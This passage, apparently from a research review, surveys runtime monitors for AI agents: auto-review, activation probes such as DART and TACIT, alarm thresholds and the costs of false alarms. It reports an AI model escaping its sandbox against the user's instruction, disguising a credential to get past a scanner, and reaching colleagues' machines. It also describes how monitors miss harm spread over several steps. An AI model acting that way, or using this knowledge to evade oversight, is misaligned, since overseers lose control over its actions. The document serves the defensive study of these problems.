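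*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used auto-review internally, with GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting as the reviewer at the time. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

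These counts measure convenience. They don't include how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful or how many of the seven refusals were mistaken. The researchers measured safety separately, mostly on synthetic cases. The reviewer caught 90.3% of cases in which the agent overreached and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When the prompt injection test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the reviewer caught 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed those cases because the harm was not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with it.

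The published results included warnings. In OpenAI's tests, attackers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving a command. An agent that deliberately hid its intentions could also submit a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

The test by Trajectory Labs is a partial outside check. Prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex 19.03% of the time with full access and no reviewer, and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. The reviewer therefore reduced successful attacks by about 70%. Auto mode could not show as large an effect because the Claude models already resisted nearly all the attacks. Anthropic commissioned this test of a competitor's product, and Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model. The test used Codex version 0.144.5, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review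 shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Codex and Claude Code leave different actions unchecked. In the repository run, the upload at step 5 needs the network, so Codex would send it to the reviewer even if a script had hidden its purpose. But a command that deleted the project's source code would stay inside the sandbox and run without review. Claude Code would send the same command to its classifier, which might not recognise the danger. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tasks would never have reached its reviewer.

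### OpenAI's monitoring of long-running agents

A reviewer that checks an agent's requests to leave a sandbox cannot stop an agent that gets out without asking. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes such a case, involving an internal model trained to work on its own for very long periods. During an evaluation, the user told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's public instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and made the public submission.

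In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner detected an access credential in its first attempt and blocked it, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome. The model had stated its purpose in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. A monitor that read this text could have used it as evidence, but Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from its classifier to keep the classifier from being misled. Anthropic regards monitoring the agent's reasoning as a complement to auto mode.

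OpenAI suspended internal access to the model after incidents like these. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and turned the observed failures into new tests. It also built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory, as it develops, for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

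To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low in severity. It published no counts, miss rate or false alarm rate. The comparison is also imprecise because the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the recreated situations.

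In one miss, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and the command had no effect only because it timed out. This suggests that the severity label depends partly on luck. In another miss, the model connected to several of its user's other machines without a good reason and tried to reach some that belonged to colleagues.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It had deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious, and was still adjusting it to interrupt users less often. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Alex Heath in an interview quoted on the blog thezvi that the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and "these new monitoring systems". OpenAI had also recently paused training of its upcoming Astra model for two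 weeks, and a larger training run remained on hold while it added safeguards.

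## Detecting harm that is spread over many steps

OpenAI's long-running model got around its restrictions through actions that could each look acceptable. Most of the monitors described so far check whether the next call is wrong, so they can miss cases where the calls are harmful only in combination.

### Why a check on each call does not fire

Suppose the user in the repository example asks the agent to find out why a test fails, write up the cause and publish the documentation. The agent opens the settings file because the failing test mentions it. It writes a troubleshooting note that quotes the settings, including a password, and saves the note in the documentation folder. Two steps later it publishes the folder. The agent has a good reason to read the file, is free to write notes and has permission to publish, but the three actions together leak the password.

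A rule that checks single calls matches nothing here. Even the narrow rule that keeps password files on the machine doesn't fire, because the published file is a note. The broader rule in MENTOR's notation would block the publication, but whoever writes such a rule has to foresee the combination. With 20 tools, there are 400 ordered pairs of calls and 8,000 ordered triples, most of them harmless.

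*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentSpec, a rule system that blocks calls the user's task never authorised, on MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark that splits harmful tasks into user requests that are each permissible. AgentSpec blocked nothing, and between 80% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. It stopped every attack on all six models in part of AgentDojo, where an injected attack needs one forbidden call, which the rules can detect.

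### Maximum, mean and running total

One remedy is to score every step and combine the scores. Let sₜ be the harm score at step t, from 0 to 1. Three simple combinations are

maximum: Mₜ = max(s₁, …, sₜ)

mean: Sₜ = (s₁ + … + sₜ) / t

running total with decay: Rₜ = λ × Rₜ₋₁ + sₜ, starting from R₀ = 0

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how quickly old scores fade. The table shows the mean and the running total, with λ at 0.8, for two invented six-step runs. One has a single spike at step 5, and the other rises slowly.

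| Step | Spike: score | Mean | Running total | Slow rise: score | Mean | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 1.14 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 1.01 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 1.52 |

Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for the maximum, 0.3 for the mean and 1 for the running total. The maximum catches the spike at step 5 but misses the slow rise, which never gets above 0.6. The mean catches only the slow rise, at step 5. The running total catches both at step 5.

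One weakness of the running total is that harmless scores add up too. If every step scores s, the total levels off at s / (1 − λ), or 5s here. A harmless run that scores 0.1 at each step levels off at 0.5 and never triggers an alarm, but one that scores 0.25 triggers it at step 8. Without decay, even the first run would reach the threshold at step 10. Decay prevents this by shrinking older scores, which count for only about 11% of their original value after ten steps. As a result, the scores for two halves of a harmful plan that lie 30 steps apart would hardly add up at all.

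### DART, a running total of shifts in the model's state

Wang and colleagues built a monitor called DART that adds up changes in the agent's activations. Whenever a user message or tool result enters the context, DART reads the activation of the last token at one chosen layer. If hᵢ is this activation before segment i and hᵢ₊₁ the activation after it, then

rᵢ = (hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ) · u

Aₜ = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ

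Here u is a direction that separates harmful shifts from harmless ones. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation moves from (1, 1) to (2, 1) and then to (4, 2). The two shifts are (1, 0) and (2, 1), which score 0.6 and 2.0, so the total is 2.6. DART raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using harmless runs.

The total has no decay, but it is also less of a memory than it seems. In the sum, all the intermediate activations cancel:

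Aₜ = (hₜ₊₁ − h₀) · u

In the example, the overall shift of (3, 1) also scores 2.6. The starting activation h₀ depends only on the system prompt, so for a fixed system prompt the total is a linear probe on the current activation, minus a constant. If a later segment moves the activation back, the total falls again, and it reflects earlier steps only if the current activation retains a trace of them. The separate scores are still useful for attribution, since the largest rᵢ identifies the segment that moved the model most.

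Choosing u was difficult because harmless shifts need not average zero along it, even when u is the obvious choice, the average harmful shift minus the average harmless shift. In one diagnostic with Qwen3-8B, each harmless segment lowered the total by about 6 on average. Five such segments would lower it by about 30, so an attack that then added 20 would still leave the total below its starting point. In all 40 harmful runs in that diagnostic, the total peaked at the opening segment.

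DART removes the part of the direction that reflects ordinary drift. If w is the original direction and d is the average harmless shift, scaled to length 1, then

u = w − (w · d) d

With w = (3, 4) and d = (0, 1), the result is (3, 0), so a shift along d now scores zero. DART does the same for the directions in which harmless shifts vary most. These directions mainly reflect how far the run has progressed, whether a segment came from a user or a tool, and which tool it was.

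The researchers tested DART on six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using 40 harmful and 40 harmless runs per model on each benchmark. AUROC is the ranking measure that Chrabąszcz and colleagues used for their probes. Here, guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Measure | MT-AgentRisk | ASEval |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm lies | In every user turn | In one or two injected segments of an otherwise harmless run |
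| Average length | 3.2 turns | 6.7 segments |
| AUROC | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Harmful runs flagged | 100% | 60% to 85% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 0% to 28%, average 12% | 0% |
| Attack success, without and with DART | 84%, 25% | 97%, 52% |
| Harmless runs without a refusal, without and with DART | 93%, 85% | 97%, 97% |

Removing the drift improved detection on ASEval, where the original direction had flagged only 7% to 40% of the harmful runs. There were no false alarms there, but zero out of 40 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

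When DART raises an alarm, it adds a reminder that quotes the suspicious segment and tells the agent not to act on it, then lets the agent continue, which is why a quarter of the attacks on MT-AgentRisk succeeded although DART had flagged all of them. In a separate test on prompt injection, the reminder raised attack success on some small models, from 33% to 87% in the worst case, apparently because the models followed the quoted text. Removing the segment from the context instead kept attack success at or below 9% on every model tested, but usually left more tasks unfinished.

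DART added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per monitored step. On the same computer, a defence that simulates possible future actions and judges them took about 6.7 seconds, longer than the 3.9 seconds the Qwen3-8B agent took for a whole step. The original simulation models were unavailable, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt this defence with a general-purpose model that simulated three futures of two actions each. The comparison therefore covers speed but not accuracy. Almost all of DART's added time comes from processing the context a second time. Software that read the activation during the agent's normal computation would need only the final multiplication, which takes about 0.02 milliseconds.

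### Judging a whole run from one set of activations

Another approach uses a language model to combine information across steps. Jiao and Anderson, whose invoice example showed an unauthorised payment with no harmful message, feed the complete record of a run to an unmodified language model. Their monitor, TACIT, computes a harm score by applying a linear probe to the activations at one layer, either from the last token or averaged over all tokens. The last token's activation can reflect the request, the tool descriptions and every action together. The language model doesn't have to be the agent's own, so TACIT can also monitor agents whose activations are inaccessible.

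The researchers first tested whether activations contain information that is missing from a guard model's verdict. They took 180 pairs of runs with identical messages and actions, which differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. In one pair, for example, the unsafe version's description no longer makes clear which field should hold the password. Three guard models did no better than chance at giving the unsafe version the higher score. But a direction in the activations ranked the pairs correctly up to 94% of the time inside the guards and 98% inside general-purpose models. Its accuracy was close to chance when the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never used.

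A second direction, estimated from harmful text, was nearly orthogonal to this one and transferred poorly to the tool pairs. A probe trained only on harmful prose may therefore miss harmful tool use. But the pairs cover only one narrow hazard, and their labels describe a risk in the tool's documentation rather than observed damage.

For the main test, Jiao and Anderson pooled 9,487 runs from six collections: R-Judge (571), TraceSafe (2,250), ATBench (1,000), ASSEBench (2,293), OpenAgentSafety (1,298) and AgentDojo (2,075). They set aside 1,900 for testing. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs, where 100 is perfect. For the second column, they held out each collection in turn, training TACIT on the other five and testing it on the one held out. The guard models are the released versions throughout.

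| Monitor | Trained on part of every collection | Tested on an unseen collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, linear probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, several layers of Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| TACIT, linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| TACIT, several layers of Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |

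Most of the apparent advantage of activations over text in the first column disappears in the second. On an unseen collection, the simple probe on Qwen3-4B led AgentDoG by only 1.5 points, and the one on Llama-3.1-8B trailed it. Much of the original lead must have come from familiarity with each collection's tasks and labels. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data roughly matched the several-layer version of TACIT, which supports this explanation. The stronger argument for the probe may be that it trained in about a sixth of the time that fine-tuning took.

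TACIT classifies finished runs, so these scores don't measure how early it could raise an alarm. It takes about 40 milliseconds per run, so an operator could easily apply it after every step. But unless it is trained on unfinished runs, it might do badly on them, as AgentDoG did when Zheng and colleagues tested it on single steps.

### Detecting an attack is different from detecting the agent's decision

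The most serious objection to these monitors is that their scores may measure whether the agent has read a prompt injection, rather than whether it will follow or ignore it. A probe that detects only the injection can look like an excellent early-warning system even if it can't predict what the agent will do next.

Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, distinguishes exposure, where the agent's context contains an injected instruction, from commitment, where the agent goes on to take the unsafe action. He tested 280 runs of Qwen2.5-7B in AgentDojo's office environment. Each run had three steps, and the agent chose its action at the third. He trained a probe in the usual way, to distinguish unsafe runs from all others, and counted a flag at either of the first two steps as an early warning.

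| Type of run | Runs | Flagged before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Attack present, agent chose an unsafe action | 141 | 141 |
| Attack present, agent behaved safely | 99 | 99 |
| No attack | 40 | 18 |

The probe flagged every attacked run, so a flag on one of them did not indicate whether the agent would comply. The first row's apparently perfect early detection is therefore misleading. Of all 258 flagged runs, 55% ended in an unsafe action, only slightly more than the 50% among all 280 runs.

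In the repository example, suppose the file the agent reads at step 1 contains a hidden instruction to upload the passwords. An exposure detector could fire at step 1 whether the agent uploads the passwords at step 5 or ignores the instruction and finishes the work. An alert four steps before the upload would count as a prediction of it only if the detector did not also fire when the agent ignored the instruction.

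The problem lies partly in the training data. An injected instruction changes the model's activations strongly, so if most unsafe runs contain one and some safe runs don't, a probe can easily learn to detect the injection instead of the unsafe behaviour. Sinha proposes training only on attacked runs, labelled by the agent's behaviour. Runs in both classes then contain an injection, so the probe must rely on some other difference. He also recommends reporting results for attacked and unattacked runs separately.

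Retraining the probe only on attacked runs helped to a degree. The original probe's AUROC for predicting an unsafe action among attacked runs was 0.672, while a retrained logistic probe reached 0.853 using activations from before the action. The AUROC dropped to 0.795 when Sinha put all runs of the same user task in either the training data or the test data. The same kind of retrained probe reached 0.896 on a Mistral model and 0.912 on an OLMo model.

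The improvement did not depend on access to activations, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the visible text scored 0.855 on the Qwen runs, practically the same as the logistic probe. Qwen's own prediction of whether it would comply scored only 0.615. The logistic probe would also raise many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe runs, it flagged 34% of the runs in which the agent resisted the attack. On four unfamiliar styles of attack, its AUROC fell to 0.572, although a simpler probe did better, at 0.756.

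The objection applies to DART's results on ASEval, where each harmful run contains injected instructions and its harmless counterpart does not, so a detector that responded only to exposure to injected instructions could do well. In a control test, Wang and colleagues inserted harmless instructions in the same form as an attack. Their probe flagged 98% of them, compared with 100% of the malicious ones and none of the long passages without instructions. They concluded that the direction mainly detects whether an instruction was injected and, more weakly, whether it is harmful.

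MT-AgentRisk contains no injected text, so detection there must rely on something else, perhaps the harmful aim that emerges from the user's requests. But the agents went along with 84% of the attacks, so the benchmark has few runs in which an agent met a harmful plan and declined. On a benchmark where the agent itself decided to act unsafely, with no injection or gradual build-up, the signal was weak, with an AUROC of at most 0.71.

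An exposure alarm can still be useful if the response to it is mild. Stopping the run would interrupt an agent even when it had resisted the attack, and would let anyone who can plant text in a web page stop its work. A warning or a second check is less disruptive. In 32 harmless situations, DART's reminder never stopped Qwen3-14B from making a tool call, and the model chose the same function as before in 94% of them.

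### From a good score to a usable alarm

Even a probe that predicts the agent's decision needs an alarm threshold, and AUROC does not measure performance at any particular threshold. For example, if 90 of 100 harmless runs score 0.1, the other ten score 0.95, and every harmful run scores 0.9, then the harmful runs outrank 90% of the harmless ones and the AUROC is 0.90. But if the operator can accept false alarms on at most 5% of harmless runs, the monitor can raise alarms only on scores above 0.95, so it misses every harmful run.

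*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found almost exactly this on AgentDojo. The probes read Qwen2.5-7B's activations just after an injected tool result and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attack. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any of the safe attempts triggered the monitor. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which an attempt turned unsafe.

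At the threshold meant to give 10% false alarms, another activation probe caught 20 of these cases, but its actual false alarm rate was 18.7%. A monitor that combined activations with text caught 22, with 20.0% false alarms. A monitor that used only text and other visible information caught the same 22 cases at the same false alarm rate, so activations added no clear benefit, as in Sinha's tests.

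Counting ten attempts together is a severe test, which Gao describes as a stress audit for systems that retry a task. It also reflects the problem that TS-Guard's false alarms illustrated earlier, since a rate that looks low for one reading can be high for a whole run. If each of n readings in a harmless run has a false alarm probability of p, then

p ≤ probability of at least one false alarm ≤ n × p

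The probability stays at p only if all the readings rise and fall together. Gao solves this by recording the highest score in each harmless run and setting the threshold from those maxima, so that the false alarm rate applies to whole runs.

This takes more harmless runs than many studies have. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless runs. The actual false alarm rate can exceed 5% only if none of the m scores is in the top 5% of harmless scores, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. To keep this risk below 5%, m must be at least 59. For a 10% false alarm rate, 29 runs are enough. On a second benchmark, in which agents work in a browser, Gao had only 23 independent harmless task types and therefore set no threshold, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

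Even when a threshold is set on enough runs, the false-alarm rate can miss its target if real use differs from those runs. Gao had 100 harmless cases for AgentDojo but got about twice the intended rate of false alarms. Wang and colleagues also aimed for 10% with DART, but it flagged 28% of harmless runs on one of the six models.

### Measuring how early a monitor intervenes

An alarm also has to come at the right time. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, define an early intervention rate for this. For each harmful run, they mark the first step at which the agent departs from its task in a harmful way. An alarm counts as timely if it comes at that step or at most three steps later:

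early intervention rate = harmful runs with a timely first alarm / all harmful runs with an alarm

Suppose the first harmful step is step 6. An alarm at step 7 is timely. An alarm at step 11 gets no credit because it is late, and one at step 2 gets none because the agent had done nothing wrong yet. A second measure, the intervention gap, is the step of the alarm minus the first harmful step, so the gaps for these three alarms are 1, 5 and −4.

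The test set contains 108 harmful runs and 108 harmless counterparts. Runs in the full collection average 12.7 steps. The last column multiplies the early intervention rate by the share of harmful runs flagged, because a monitor could have a high early intervention rate while missing most harmful runs.

| Monitor | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Average gap in steps | Harmful runs with a timely alarm |
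|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | −5.0 | 20% |
| 23 types of written constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | −5.3 | 2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as a judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | −0.4 | 85% |
| Patterns first, then the judge | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | −2.7 | 30% |

The text patterns flagged most harmful runs, but usually in response to harmless code several steps before the harm began. Alarms at random steps would have had an early intervention rate of 24%. The combined monitor had the same fault because a strong pattern match could trigger a final verdict. In Anthropic's cascades, by contrast, a flag from the first stage leads only to a closer check.

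Felicia and colleagues tested only one broad set of patterns, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time use. A narrow rule about one project's password file could behave quite differently. The judge's result is limited too, because language models wrote the runs from templates of real incidents, and the records are tidier than production logs. The judge also detected some kinds of harm later than others, with an early intervention rate of 100% for destructive actions but 72% for agents that gave themselves extra access rights.

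The three-step allowance is generous for irreversible actions. If the first harmful step deletes a database, an alarm three steps later still counts as early, although the data is gone. The judge checked actions before they ran and typically raised its alarm at the harmful step itself, so it would often have prevented the damage. Every harmful run in StepShield has one identifiable step where the harm begins, so a high score doesn't show that a monitor can recognise a harmful plan whose steps are each permissible on their own.

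### The tested runs are short

Agents can work for hundreds of steps, but the evidence on harm spread over time comes from much shorter runs.

| Tests | Length of the runs |
|---|---|
| Sinha | 3 steps |
| Wang and colleagues, MT-AgentRisk | 3.2 user turns on average |
| Wang and colleagues, ASEval | 6.7 segments on average |
| Felicia and colleagues | 12.7 steps on average |
| Gao, AgentDojo | Readings taken just after an injected tool result, not over a whole run |
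| Jiao and Anderson | Finished runs, shortened to at most 16,384 tokens |

In a three-step run, a monitor can give at most two steps of warning. Short runs also leave little room for harm to build up. Wang and colleagues compared reminders that name the most suspicious segment with reminders that name the two most suspicious. Naming two might suit an attack spread over many turns, but on MT-AgentRisk the choice affected only two of 160 harmful runs, so the comparison could not show which works better.

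Small errors that hardly matter over seven segments could become large over hundreds. Even after Wang and colleagues removed most of the drift, each harmless ASEval segment still raised DART's total on Qwen3-8B by about 0.9 on average. That adds roughly 6 over a typical test run, but would add about 180 over 200 segments if it continued at the same rate. The drift may well level off, since activations do not move in one direction forever, but the tests were too short to show whether it does. A threshold set on seven-segment runs is therefore a poor guide for a 200-segment agent. Gao calculates that an operator who wants no more than 5% false alarms would need at least 59 independent harmless runs of the full length.

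## The cost in computing, delay, false alarms and lost work

Safeguards that act throughout a run need training, use computing power, can delay the agent, and can stop or spoil legitimate work. Developers have to train them once, and again with each update. The computing needed grows with the number of tokens or calls the safeguard checks, and the delay depends on whether the agent can carry on while a check runs. A method that is light on training and computing can still block legitimate work. Rerouting, for example, takes little training and needs no second model, but it nearly tripled the share of harmless requests that Llama-3-8B refused.

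### Training and computing

A classifier usually needs more than one round of training. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then narrowed the classifier to block fewer of them. Over several weeks, staff rewrote its rules, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained it. Much of the cost of this work is probably people's time, and it recurs with each new model or threat.

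The extra computing is almost nothing for a linear probe, but came to about a quarter of the model's own cost for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. For an action monitor, the length of the run can matter as much as the size of the monitor. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens to the record, and the monitor reads the whole record before every call. Over n steps it reads

500 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 500 × n(n + 1)/2

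tokens. For 100 steps this is about 2.5 million tokens, although the record itself has only 50,000. A monitor avoids most of the repetition if, like a streaming classifier, it stores its earlier computations, in what engineers call a KV cache.

The guarded model already has such a cache, so it can rate its own conversation with little extra computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After each response, the software adds a short instruction, and the same Claude model rates the safety of the conversation in a few tokens. At a false alarm rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed. The rating also comes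 too late to stop the response it judges. It includes a priority score for human review, and a 1% false alarm rate is easier to accept when a flag leads to a review than when it blocks the user.

### Checks that run alongside and checks that block

A streaming classifier can work while the guarded model writes. If the model needs g seconds per token and the classifier needs c, each token takes

side by side: the larger of g and c

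one after the other: g + c

Suppose the model takes 20 milliseconds to generate each token and the classifier takes 5 milliseconds to check it. If the classifier checks each token while the model generates the next, a 1,000-token response takes 20 seconds, plus 5 milliseconds to check the last token. The same response would take 25 seconds if the model waited for each check before continuing.

An action monitor can't hide its delay in this way, because the tool must not run before the verdict. If the model needs m seconds for a step, the check c and the tool u, a run of n steps takes

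T = n × (m + c + u)

A monitor that delays each of n calls by c seconds adds n × c seconds to the run. A two-second check adds more than three minutes to a run of 100 calls, and even DART's delay of 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step would add 14 to 56 seconds.

A cascade shortens the average check. If the first stage takes c₁ seconds and sends a share q of the calls to a second stage that takes c₂, then

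average check = c₁ + q × c₂

If the first stage takes 0.5 seconds, the second takes 4, and the first sends 8.5% of calls to the second, as auto mode's first stage did with ordinary calls, checking takes an average of 0.84 seconds per call. That is 84 seconds per 100 calls, compared with 450 seconds if both stages ran on every call.

Some of the remaining delay can overlap with other work. A monitor can process the history while the agent is still writing a tool call, so it only has the call left to read. The software can start a tool that only reads data and hold back the result until the monitor's verdict arrives, but it cannot do this with a payment or an email. The longest delays come from asking the user for approval, because an agent may wait an hour if its user is at lunch.

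### How errors add up over a run

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags each harmless call with probability f. It passes one such call with probability 1 − f. If its errors are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so

probability of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At auto mode's published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a run with 100 checked calls has about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰), assuming errors are independent. Calls that skip the monitor, such as simple file reads, do not count towards the 100.

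| False alarm rate per call | 10 calls | 100 calls | 500 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |

To keep the chance of a false alarm in a 100-call run below 5%, an operator needs a per-call false-alarm rate f below 1 − 0.95^(1/100), which is about 0.05%, or one false alarm in roughly 1,950 calls.

The same formula applies to misses. If a monitor misses 17% of harmful actions, as auto mode did on Anthropic's set of real overreaching actions, the chance that it misses at least one of three is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The chance that it misses all three is 0.17³, or 0.5%. The 43% applies if each action does damage by itself, such as three separate deletions. If the harm requires all three actions to succeed, blocking any one of them prevents it, so the 0.5% applies.

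A monitor that misjudges one call will often misjudge similar ones, so real errors tend to cluster. Clustering lowers the chance that a run contains any errors. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 20% of calls in the 2% of runs that involve an unusual project, and none in the others. The average rate is still 0.4%, but only about 2% of 100-call runs contain a false alarm, compared with 33% if errors were independent. Each affected run has about 20 false alarms, enough to reach auto mode's limit and make the user approve actions by hand.

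Clustering makes the monitor less likely to miss at least one of the three harmful actions, but more likely to miss all three. If its verdicts on them always agreed, the first probability would fall from 43% to 17%, and the second would rise from 0.5% to 17%. A plan that needs all three actions would then be much more likely to succeed than if the verdicts were independent.

The risk can be higher than the formula gives when an agent reacts to the monitor. If a blocked agent tries the same harmful action in three ways, the chance that one gets through is again 43%, provided each attempt is equally easy to detect. The chance is higher if later attempts are harder to detect, as when OpenAI's long-running model disguised a credential.

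### What happens after an alarm

The effect of a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If s is the probability that a harmless run fails because of its false alarms, then

share of harmless runs lost = [1 − (1 − f)ⁿ] × s

If 33% of harmless runs trigger a false alarm, an operator who ends every flagged run loses all of those runs. If nine in ten flagged runs can recover instead, the operator loses 3.3% of harmless runs.

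| Response | After a false alarm | After a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The model's text becomes incoherent | The agent's software receives text it cannot use and no reason for it | The harmful text is useless, but the software still has to detect the breakdown and end the run |
| The software stops the response | The task stays unfinished | The harm ends there, if the stop came early enough |
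| The monitor blocks the call and gives a reason | The agent loses a few steps and can try another way | The agent may look for a way around the block |
| A weaker model takes over | The work continues, possibly at lower quality | The user gets less capable help, which is safe only if the weaker model can't do the same harm |
| The software asks the user | The agent waits, and the user has one more request to read | The outcome depends on how carefully the user reads |

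In the test by Mou and colleagues, agents completed about twice as many tasks when the guard returned its analysis to the agent as when it ended the run, with almost no loss of safety. But the attacks in that test were prompt injections. An agent whose own task is harmful has no legitimate work to return to, and feedback may only help it rephrase.

Stopping a run partway can also leave work half-finished. In the repository run, stopping at step 5 leaves several edited files and a failing test. Asking the user avoids this, but Anthropic's test with paid reviewers showed that it does not scale. It is most useful for rare actions that are hard to reverse.

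### When a weaker model takes over

In 2026 Anthropic began using the fourth response on a large scale. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into another model, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company had set the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and acknowledged that they sometimes caught harmless requests. The 5% includes justified fallbacks, as The Hacker News (2026) points out, so it is an upper limit on disruption rather than a false alarm rate.

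An average over all sessions is also a poor guide for users whose work resembles what the classifiers look for. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, cites Anthropic's documents as showing that the classifiers triggered 42% of the time on Frontier-Bench, a set of hard technical tasks. In Anthropic's runs of this benchmark, Opus 4.8 took over after such refusals, so Fable 5's published score partly reflects the weaker model's work.

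Anthropic has since reduced the number of fallbacks several times:

| Change | Effect on interventions |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 compared with Fable 5, cyber classifiers, July 2026 | About 85% fewer expected |
| Same comparison on Frontier-Bench | From 42% to 5% |
| Fable 5's new biology classifier, August 2026 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing |
| Fable 5.2 compared with Fable 5.1 | About 55% fewer blocks in early tests |

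The first figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, and the last from Anthropic tests reported in Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*. All four count interventions of every kind, so they do not show how many of the removed ones were false alarms or whether misses increased. Opus 5 is less capable than Mythos 5 at turning vulnerabilities into attacks, so Anthropic gave it looser classifiers. Part of the first reduction therefore comes from a change in policy, not in accuracy. Fable 5's biology classifier still sends professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for such research.

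Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger the fallback to a weaker model. The software reruns the blocked request on that model, which stays in place for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. A single false alarm early in an agent's long run could therefore lower the quality of every later step. Even after the user switches back, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again.

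If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation. For developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's API, switching is off until they configure it. A blocked request then returns a success code and a stop reason, so an agent whose software checks only for error codes could treat the block as a finished answer.

Switching to the weaker model also takes extra computing, because that model has no cache of the conversation and must process all of it again. Anthropic gives customers a credit for the reprocessing but charges for the new answer and for any text the first model wrote before the block.

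The method protects against harm that only the stronger model can do. It offers little protection in the repository run, because uploading a password file takes no special skill and the weaker model could do it too.

### Defence training that made agents fail

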